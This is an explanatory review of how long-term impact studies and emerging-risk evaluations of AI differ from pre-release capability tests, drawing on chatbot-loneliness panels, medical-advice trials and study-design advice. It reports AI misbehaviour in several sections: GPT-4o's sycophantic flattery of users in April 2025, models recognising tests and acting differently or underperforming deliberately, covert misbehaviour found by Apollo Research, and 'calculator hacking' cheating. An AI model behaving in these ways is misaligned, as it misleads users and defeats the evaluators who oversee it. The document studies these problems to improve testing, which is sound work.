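# Long-term impact studies and emerging-risk evaluation in independent AI testing

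## What long-term impact studies and emerging-risk evaluations are

General-purpose AI means models and systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that can do a wide range of tasks. Most safety testing of these systems consists of capability tests, in which a developer or an outside team sets a model tasks under fixed conditions, usually before release, and records what it can do. Two other kinds of testing start from what happens once people use the system. In a long-term impact study, researchers measure changes in people, organisations or society over weeks to years of AI use. In an emerging-risk evaluation, they look for a harm that no standard test covers and make a first measurement of how common and serious it is.

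"Long-term impact study" and "emerging-risk evaluation" are not standard terms. Researchers do the same work under several other names, and some use "emerging risk" to mean something else, so people who commission or read this work need to check how each document uses the terms.

### A year-long panel and a first count

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. This was a panel study, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions several times and compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. People who felt more isolated at one survey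 tended to report more social chatbot use at the next, and people whose use had gone up tended to report more isolation four months later. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, weak connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted weaker connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, which seems right because the link from chatbot use to later isolation depends on a single survey question.

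Panels also lose participants over time. This loss, called attrition, matters because those who leave may differ from those who stay. Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, a news account of the research, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Attrition was higher in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so their exposure (how much, how often and in what form a participant uses the system) had dropped to zero.

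An emerging-risk evaluation often begins with a signal, an early indication that a new harm may exist, such as a cluster of user reports. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) searched for signals in 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to sort the posts into themes, without fixing the topics beforehand, and tracked how often each theme came up. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for mental health support, became more frequent almost as soon as OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. When run on the historical data, the team's monitoring method detects the rise by October 2024. The model's behaviour was not widely debated in public until April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users excessively.

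This measures posts, though, rather than people. Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated, and they write about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Dai and colleagues compare their result with an OpenAI usage report in which companionship and social-emotional topics made up only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages. The two findings are compatible, because a small share of messages can still matter a great deal to the people who send them, but neither gives the number of people harmed. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), another study of Reddit, treats such posts as "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harm.

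Counting the people affected by a harm requires asking people. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a UNICEF figure for a harm that cheap image tools have recently made common: within a year, 1.2 million children across 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes. This is a first count of how common the harm is. Casper and Mindermann list measuring how badly it affects the children among the research still to do.

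### Comparison groups and randomised trials

A panel can show that two things change together, but it is harder to show that one causes the other. Someone who is sliding into depression may both feel more isolated and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot caused neither change. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, relocations and other large events to rule out some of these explanations, but no survey can cover them all. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, lists such confounding factors as one of the two main reasons why the societal effects of AI are hard to gauge.

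The usual remedy is a comparison group of people or organisations that don't use the AI under study, or use a different version of it, to show what would have happened otherwise. The comparison is most trustworthy when participants are assigned to groups at random, as in a randomised trial. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk with a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. Random assignment should put roughly equal numbers of depressed people, busy people and gadget lovers in each group. If the groups then differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely reason.

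Trials give more certainty about causes but tend to be short. Three weeks is little time for loneliness to develop, and few people would let a researcher control their access to a chatbot for a whole year. Much of the disagreement about how AI affects its users arises because short studies can isolate a cause, while long ones mostly cannot.

### The layered schemes behind the two kinds

Several attempts to sort AI testing into layers include both kinds of work. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, argued that whether a capability does harm depends on who uses it, for what and in what surroundings. It therefore proposed three layers of evaluation, each adding more context. At the capability layer, evaluators test the system by itself. At the human interaction layer, they study people using it, and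 at the systemic impact layer, they study the society, economy or natural environment around it.

Misinformation is their worked example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Evaluators need human participants to find out whether anyone believes those statements, because that depends on the reader and on how the product presents its output. Studies of individual users won't show whether public trust in the media then declines, because that depends on fact-checkers, institutions and sharing habits.

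Long-term impact studies belong to the upper two layers. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects on users appear only over time, and that some harms are too small to detect in any one person's conversations but are clear across a population. They also distinguish exploratory evaluation, which is open-ended probing of the system or of how people use it, from directed evaluation, in which someone picks a harm, defines it in observable terms and measures it. An emerging-risk evaluation in effect starts with exploratory evaluation and moves to directed evaluation.

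The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* has four layers, sorted by method:

- model testing, mostly with fixed sets of prompts
- red-teaming, in which people hunt for ways to make the system misbehave
- field testing, under real-world conditions
- long-term impact assessment, the monitoring of effects on people, organisations and society

The *International AI Safety Report* describes all four layers as "necessary but not sufficient". Researchers have not yet established how valid and reliable each layer's methods are, or how to combine results across layers. The search for unknown harms comes before the four layers, under risk identification, along with channels for public complaints, incident databases, and "crowd audits" in which ordinary users look for problems together. A commissioner who buys one test from each layer could therefore still have nobody looking for harms that have not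 yet been identified.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that scientists, developers and officials first agreed in 2025 and revised in July 2026, with more than 100 contributors. Its section on downstream impact assessment covers both kinds of work, including field tests, studies with human participants, analysis of usage data, and forecasts of harms that have not yet occurred. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, compare field testing with drug trials, which start small and controlled and widen step by step. They call the assessment of societal impacts "greatly under-emphasized" in current research. Because chatbots had reinforced some vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans over the previous year, the priorities in the 2026 revision now include real-world trials of mental-health effects, with cautious and gradual rollout.

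Systemic impact, long-term impact and downstream impact overlap but are not the same. A three-week trial with chatbot users counts as human interaction research under the 2023 scheme, but could count as either field testing or long-term assessment under the 2025 scheme. The word "emerging" is more ambiguous. Weidinger and colleagues apply it to risks they anticipate from foreseeable capabilities, and they call a risk established once someone has observed an instance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the international report, use it for risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Here, a risk is emerging if there are early signs of harm but no standard test measures it. The attachment that Dai and colleagues tracked on Reddit is emerging in this sense, although under Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 definition it was established as soon as someone observed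 the first case.

The word "impact" in a benchmark's title can also mislead. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a platform for translating ideas such as human flourishing into observable model behaviours. Its designers acknowledge that those behaviours must ultimately be linked to validated outcomes in people. Until then, such a score is closer to a capability test than to a long-term impact study, because it measures the model's behaviour rather than the effects on users.

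### First, second and third parties

Evaluations also differ in who carries them out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by people who are neither the developer nor contractors under its direction. It credits third parties with three strengths. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than a company could hire. Outsiders bring a wider range of backgrounds, whereas developers' staff often come from very different places and groups than the people AI harms most. Third parties also have no commercial or contractual ties to the company whose product they judge.

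Having many testers helps more in the search for new harms than in long-term studies, because more people looking are more likely to find a problem nobody has described. Following 2,000 people for a year takes one competent, funded team, and thousands of volunteers would not improve the result much. For long-term studies, independence probably matters most, because the developer has a stake in the answer and also holds the best data. Dai and colleagues, at Berkeley, worked from public posts without access to OpenAI's internal records, and Folk and Dunn had to rely on what participants remembered and chose to report.

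### How much of this work exists

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) published the largest recent count of social-impact evaluations in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. Between July and October 2025, they gathered 186 reports that developers had published with a new model and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored the sources from 0 to 3 on their evaluations of seven impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of method, and 3 a report detailed enough to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

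The gap holds for all seven impacts, but its size probably overstates the third parties' advantage. A developer's report scores zero for every impact it leaves out, while the third-party papers entered the sample through searches for those impacts. The scores also measure detail, not whether an evaluation was sound. Reuel and colleagues counted results that a developer published for a competitor's model as third-party, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that the California group had in mind.

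Hardly anyone measures the labour behind the models. Only 15 of the 186 release reports from developers (8.06 percent) cover it, and outsiders add little, since only the developer knows who did the work and on what terms. Environmental reporting used to be common but fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole explanation for what goes unreported. Reuel and colleagues heard other reasons in ten interviews with staff of model developers. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

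This count excludes long-term impact studies. Reuel and colleagues restricted it to properties that can be assessed without knowing how people use a model, which leaves out effects on trust, inequality and employment. The nearest thing to a census for those effects is an older review by Weidinger and colleagues, who collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They found few evaluations at the human interaction and systemic layers. Coverage was especially thin for harms to human autonomy, which include a chatbot exploiting a user's trust. Developers' own disclosures did not fill the gap. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, 14 large developers averaged 15 percent for openness about the downstream impact of their models, the lowest score of any area.

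The studies have at least grown larger since then. Guingrich and Graziano review earlier research on companion chatbots, including a three-week study built on seven five-minute conversations and a twelve-week study of 28 new Replika users. The 2026 panels started with one or two thousand people and ran for a year. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots as companions, still describes large-scale and longer-term evidence as "rare but growing".

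## How these tests differ from capability tests before release

A chatbot can pass every capability test and still do badly in a long-term impact study, and both results can be correct. Capability tests measure a system's immediate outputs, which *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) calls primary effects. These outputs can look fine while the system slowly changes how people live and work. The table below compares the three kinds of test.

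| | Capability test | Long-term impact study | Emerging-risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators study | The model or system by itself | People, workplaces or institutions that use it | Complaints, conversations and incidents, then the people affected |
| Time span | Days to several weeks | Weeks to years | Days to months for a first measurement |
| Comparison | Other models, earlier versions or human experts | People without the AI, or with a different version of it | Earlier periods, or users of similar products |
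| Outcome | A score, or the rate of some behaviour | A change in, for example, loneliness, skill or employment | A description of the harm and a first estimate of how common and serious it is |
| Access needed | The model, often before release | Participants, and ideally usage data and a pinned version | Public posts, incident reports, usage data and sometimes users |
| Ethics review | Rarely, unless people take part | Yes | Yes for surveys, interviews and private conversations; practice varies for public posts |
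| Decision it informs | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards | Whether to keep, change or restrict a product already in use | Whether to investigate further, add a standard test or apply a temporary safeguard |

A pinned version is a copy of a model that stays available and unchanged for the length of a study. Without one, the developer may change the product halfway through, and the researchers then can't tell which version caused the result.

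The table describes typical cases. Some testing before release also involves people, notably uplift studies, in which evaluators compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes the checks that the company ran on such updates:

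- offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality
- spot checks, informally called "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves
- safety evaluations, aimed mostly at malicious users but also covering answers about suicide and health
- a small A/B test, in which some users receive the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's

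None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model.

The A/B result was arguably worse than no result, because people often like an assistant that agrees with them, so a flattering model will tend to do well when users rate single replies. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update, and it believes this helped to weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company was therefore training and testing the model partly on whether a reply pleased someone at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted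 for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, reports that users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The problem was detected quickly because the behaviour was blatant and the model had an enormous number of users. A slower change would not provoke the same outcry. For example, the rise in posts about attachment to ChatGPT, which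 Dai and colleagues traced back to 2024, drew little public attention for months.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early. It also promised to give more weight to its hands-on testers and to announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests are probably the most useful of these changes, because the company can run them cheaply on every later version.

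Casper and Mindermann treat the episode as an example of a general bias. Most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, because a model may behave worse than anything testers find.

### Medical advice, tested with and without people

Nobody measured flattery because it wasn't on anyone's list of tests. In medicine, developers had measured the relevant knowledge thoroughly, but the results did not predict what happened when members of the public used the models.

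*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

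When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. These participants did no better than the control group at choosing the course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

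In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model, largely because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the relevant details. Participants then had trouble picking out the good suggestions, since the models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions and only about a third of these were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

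Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions matched to the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but their scores on that task were unrelated to real people's scores across the ten scenarios. This suggests that commissioners who simulate users to save money may not learn how well real people would do.

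One explanation for the difference is that medical benchmarks present a case after someone has asked the right questions and sorted the answers, whereas a patient arrives with an unsorted story. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that supplies the history therefore skips the step in which doctors do much of their diagnosing. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style and patient-style versions of medical cases on newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the format also affected how often they appeared to misjudge urgency.

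The Oxford study has limits. Its participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more or less carefully than they did. The models it tested date from 2024. Each participant handled at most two scenarios in one session, so the study doesn't show whether people improve with practice, and it isn't a long-term impact study. It falls between the columns of the table because it is a short trial with human users, which a developer could run before release.

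### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

Many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Even a sound benchmark may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. Nobody can write tests for every way a system might fail, because people will use it in too many ways.

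The Oxford results show that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a model works in practice, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model can fail in a way nobody wrote a test for. Testing with real users addresses the medical problem, but it might not have caught the flattery, since OpenAI did try the update on real users and they liked it. OpenAI needed to measure something other than whether users liked the update, and someone had to suspect that this was necessary.

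### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness has grown as models have improved. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently with ordinary users, in which case the test result is poor evidence of how it behaves with them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, based on 746 transcripts drawn from both. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

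Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted and acts on it. There is experimental evidence that some models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it.

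Casper and Mindermann report that Claude 4.6 often stated that it was being evaluated when Apollo Research tested it. This happened so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it actually pursues the aims its developers intend.

Evaluators can make their tests only so realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet used for, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. Evaluators also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model mentioned being tested about as often during safety evaluations as during ordinary use, except in tests that try to trick it into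 breaking its rules. But the report cautions that a model may recognise a test and not mention it.

The most promising response so far is to build tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, then checked the forecasts against actual traffic. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. In the simulation, the models showed signs of believing they were being tested about as rarely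 as in real traffic.

The forecasts of exact rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

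A method like this might well have revealed the flattery of April 2025 before launch, if the people running it had counted flattery as misbehaviour. It narrows the evaluation gap much more for model behaviour than for effects on users, because it generates a single reply to a past conversation, and no user reads or acts on that reply.

### What capability tests do better

Capability tests are still necessary, and for some purposes they are far better than any study of users, most obviously because they are faster. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before changing its name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If these find something worrying, the institute adds manual work that takes another week or two. The most intensive tier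 includes full red-teaming by experts and sometimes an uplift study, and can take several weeks. By contrast, the surveys alone in Folk and Dunn's panel study of loneliness took a year.

Evaluators can also repeat a capability test exactly. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave the same 45 medical cases to 22 ChatGPT models ten times each, producing 9,900 assessments. Human participants couldn't be tested this way because they would remember the cases and grow tired of them. Repeating the test shows whether a new version is better or worse than the last, and how much a model's answers vary when nothing else has changed.

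The greatest advantage of capability tests is that they can warn of a danger before anyone is exposed to it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An impact study would be no use here, because it could only measure the harm after it had happened. Capability tests also let evaluators search deliberately for rare and extreme cases that might not turn up in a million ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues say that conventional tests remain crucial for finding such cases, even though their own method forecasts everyday behaviour better.

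The AI Security Institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they don't mirror real use. It intends them to show where slower, more expensive studies are worth running.

### The objection from cost and delay

The main argument against long-term studies is practical. They cost a lot, they may keep useful products from people who would benefit, and their results come out after the developer has replaced the model. Each of these objections has some merit. Schwartz and colleagues concede that recruiting large and varied groups of people and following them over time may be beyond many individual teams. Even the Oxford study, which had no follow-up, collected its data between August and October 2024 but wasn't published until February 2026.

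Other industries have faced the same difficulty. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on case studies by experts in eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy. In those fields, strict testing before release gives strong assurance but can be slow, resource-intensive and hard to adapt. The experts on medicines pointed to a possible trade-off between testing before approval and monitoring afterwards.

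Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, answer the objection by matching the evidence required to what the product claims to be. They say a tool for one isolated task need not undergo the same evaluation as a persistent personal adviser. On this view, the seller of a program that summarises meetings can rely mostly on tests of its output, while a company that markets a companion should have evidence about sustained use. They reject the inference that a system is safe for months of use because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample, but they don't demand proof that a product is harmless before anyone may sell it. Their article is a position paper and gives no figures on cost.

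Some studies with people are cheaper than critics assume. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or roughly £3,000 for the whole sample. The doctors, software and staff time cost more, but the full cost is still small compared with the budget of any company that would release such a model.

Replaced models are a harder problem, best addressed by studying mechanisms that persist from one version to the next. Participants in the Oxford study left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered, and a new model doesn't change that. But it might compensate by asking better questions, so later researchers can use the finding to decide what to test but can't assume it still holds. Flattery should also persist in models from any developer that trains on users' approval. Newer models aren't always better, either. Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement in care-seeking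 advice across the 22 ChatGPT models, although they tested the models without users.

Findings from a long-term study can remain useful after the tested model is replaced only if the study isolates a mechanism. Li, Jiang and Liu suggest varying one thing, such as how the system responds or what it remembers, while keeping the rest similar. For example, a finding that memory of past conversations makes people more dependent could still apply to later models. A comparison of people who have ChatGPT with people who don't will become outdated as quickly as ChatGPT changes.

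While such studies run, developers can use reversible safeguards. Li, Jiang and Liu mention asking users to confirm what the system has assumed about them, giving them visible control over its memory, and limiting the reuse of personal information from one kind of conversation in another. If the study finds no harm, the developer can remove the safeguards with little lost. This eases what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed. Reversible safeguards help much less with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these models, and users can strip out the safeguards, so evidence must come before the release to affect it.

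On balance, the objection is a good reason not to require a year-long study before every release, but it gives little reason not to start one on the day a product for sustained personal use goes on sale.

### Choosing the kind of test

A commissioner can usually find the right kind of test by working through these steps in order. Many products will need more than one.

1. Write down the decision and its deadline. A study that reports after the deadline can inform only the next decision.
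2. Consider whether a single failure could cause severe or irreversible harm. If so, run capability tests before release, whatever else seems necessary.
3. Check whether anyone has described the suspected harm well enough to measure it. If not, commission an emerging-risk evaluation.
4. If the harm lies in the output itself, as with false statements or flattery, use a capability test. Where its frequency matters, build the test from realistic conversations.
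5. If the harm depends on what people do with the output, run a short trial with real users and a comparison group.
6. If the harm builds up through repeated use, or would appear in an institution and not in any one person, commission a long-term impact study. Start it at release or soon after, and keep reversible safeguards in place until it reports.

Schwartz and colleagues use the running example of a classroom chatbot that teachers and parents worry pupils will rely on too heavily. A capability test can show whether the chatbot explains fractions correctly, and a one-lesson trial can show whether pupils understand the explanation. Evaluators have to test the pupils at the end of the year to learn whether they can still do fractions without the chatbot.

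## Designing a long-term impact study

Teachers may fear that pupils will rely too heavily on a classroom chatbot. To make this fear testable, researchers state a causal question, define exposure, and choose a comparison and outcomes. They then decide how long the study will run and when to take measurements, preregister the plan, and prepare for participants dropping out and the model changing.

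### The causal question

In the classroom example, Schwartz and colleagues first define over-reliance as the risk that teachers and students will let the chatbot make decisions and judgments they should make themselves. They then look for observable behaviour, such as teachers reviewing the chatbot's material less carefully. A causal question also needs a population, a comparison and a period. For example, a study could ask whether a year of homework with the chatbot, rather than ordinary homework, lowers 12-year-olds' scores on a fractions test taken without the chatbot.

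Writing down why the effect might go either way helps researchers decide what to measure. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, asked whether a daily personal conversation with an AI tool for 28 days changes the loneliness and well-being of French adults, compared with carrying on as usual. Such conversations might help people sort out their feelings or keep them dwelling on their problems. They might also strengthen friendships or replace them. If they replace friendships, participants should eat more meals alone and meet people less often, so the researchers included both in the survey.

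The question must also specify whether it is about the effect of offering people AI or the effect of using it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot and only 17.1 percent of them used it. The estimated effects of using the chatbot were about five times as large as the effects of having access to it. A hospital deciding whether to offer such a chatbot needs the smaller figure, called the intention-to-treat effect, because most of its patients wouldn't use it either. A regulator asking how the chatbot affects its users needs the larger figure.

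### Exposure

Researchers have measured exposure in different ways. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues counted minutes per day because people exchange messages at different rates in speech and in text. *Living with AI Companions* separates how intensively people use a chatbot, how far they use it for company, and how much they tell it about themselves. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, measures exposure as the share of an agent's daily chats in which the agent used an AI suggestion. The measure should match the suspected mechanism. For example, minutes per day would count an hour spent on spreadsheet formulas as high exposure, even though that hour probably matters little for loneliness.

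Researchers should distinguish the exposure they assign from the exposure participants choose. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation, and asked for at least five minutes of use a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, but individual averages ran from about 1 minute to nearly 28. The trial can therefore show whether voice affects people differently from text, but not that long use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk longer. Readers can easily miss this difference because both results appear in the same randomised trial.

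Questions about exposure should stay the same from one survey to the next. In *Living with AI Companions*, the first survey asked people to pick one main reason for using chatbots, and the second asked them to rate each reason separately. The researchers could still test whether early companionship use predicted later use, but they couldn't measure change by subtracting one answer from the other.

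### The comparison

A study's comparison groups determine what its results can show. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a University of British Columbia news item, describes an experiment in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. After two weeks, only those who texted another student were less lonely. Comparing the chatbot with a human partner tests whether it can replace a person, and comparing it with a journal tests whether it helps more than writing alone. A study without a chatbot-free group cannot answer either question. Fang and colleagues saw loneliness fall slightly over four weeks but had no such group, so they could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

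A comparison group can also show whether an app slowed a decline. If students generally feel worse as term goes on, an app that slows the decline will seem useless unless researchers also follow students without it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app for college students, was designed to detect either an improvement in well-being or a slower decline.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of gathering long-term evidence: controlled trials, field studies and simulated users. Researchers who want to identify causes but cannot control what people do can also use randomised encouragement or natural experiments.

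| Design | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether the AI use or feature that researchers assigned caused a difference | How people behave outside the study, or what happens after it ends, usually within weeks |
| Randomised encouragement | The effect of a nudge to use AI more or less and, under an extra assumption, the effect on people who responded to it | The effect on people whom the nudge did not move |
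| Panel without randomisation | How use and outcomes change over months or years, and often which changes first | Which one causes the other |
| Natural experiment or national register | The effect of an outside event that changed access for some people and not others | Effects on outcomes that nobody recorded, or of products that arrived everywhere at once |
| Simulated users | How a model behaves in long conversations, including dangerous ones | Any effect on a real person |

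Mitchell and colleagues say randomised trials can isolate the effect of a single model behaviour, such as flattery. But scheduled participation drives people away, participants know someone is recording them, and most trials last only weeks.

Control groups that work without AI are also becoming harder to recruit. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, ran an experiment in which software developers listed their tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. When METR repeated it from August 2025, some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left out tasks for the same reason. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helps most, so METR considers its new estimate of the time saved too low and the data unreliable. METR had also cut pay from $150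 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

METR's possible remedies include shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't withhold, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop developers from withholding tasks, but even fewer would volunteer. Where AI use is already routine, comparing two versions of a product may be more practical than finding people willing to give up AI.

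**Randomised encouragement.** Here researchers nudge a random half of the participants and leave the final choice to them. The French experiment is of this kind, since participants chose their own AI tool and nobody enforced the daily conversation. The analysis has three steps:

1. Compare the outcomes of everyone who received the nudge with those of everyone who didn't, whatever they actually did.
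2. Measure how far the nudge changed AI use.
3. Divide the first result by the second.

If the nudged group ends up 0.05 points lonelier and the nudge changed the behaviour of half its members, the effect on that half is 0.1 points. This calculation is valid only if the nudge affects people solely through their AI use. That may not hold in the French experiment, because being told to talk about personal matters every day could make someone brood even if they never opened a chatbot. A third group, asked to write about the same subjects in a journal, would help separate the two effects.

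Researchers can also nudge people to use AI less. Economists have paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for several weeks, and researchers could pay heavy chatbot users to cut down. This is better when researchers suspect harm, because they don't have to ask anyone to take on more of the risk.

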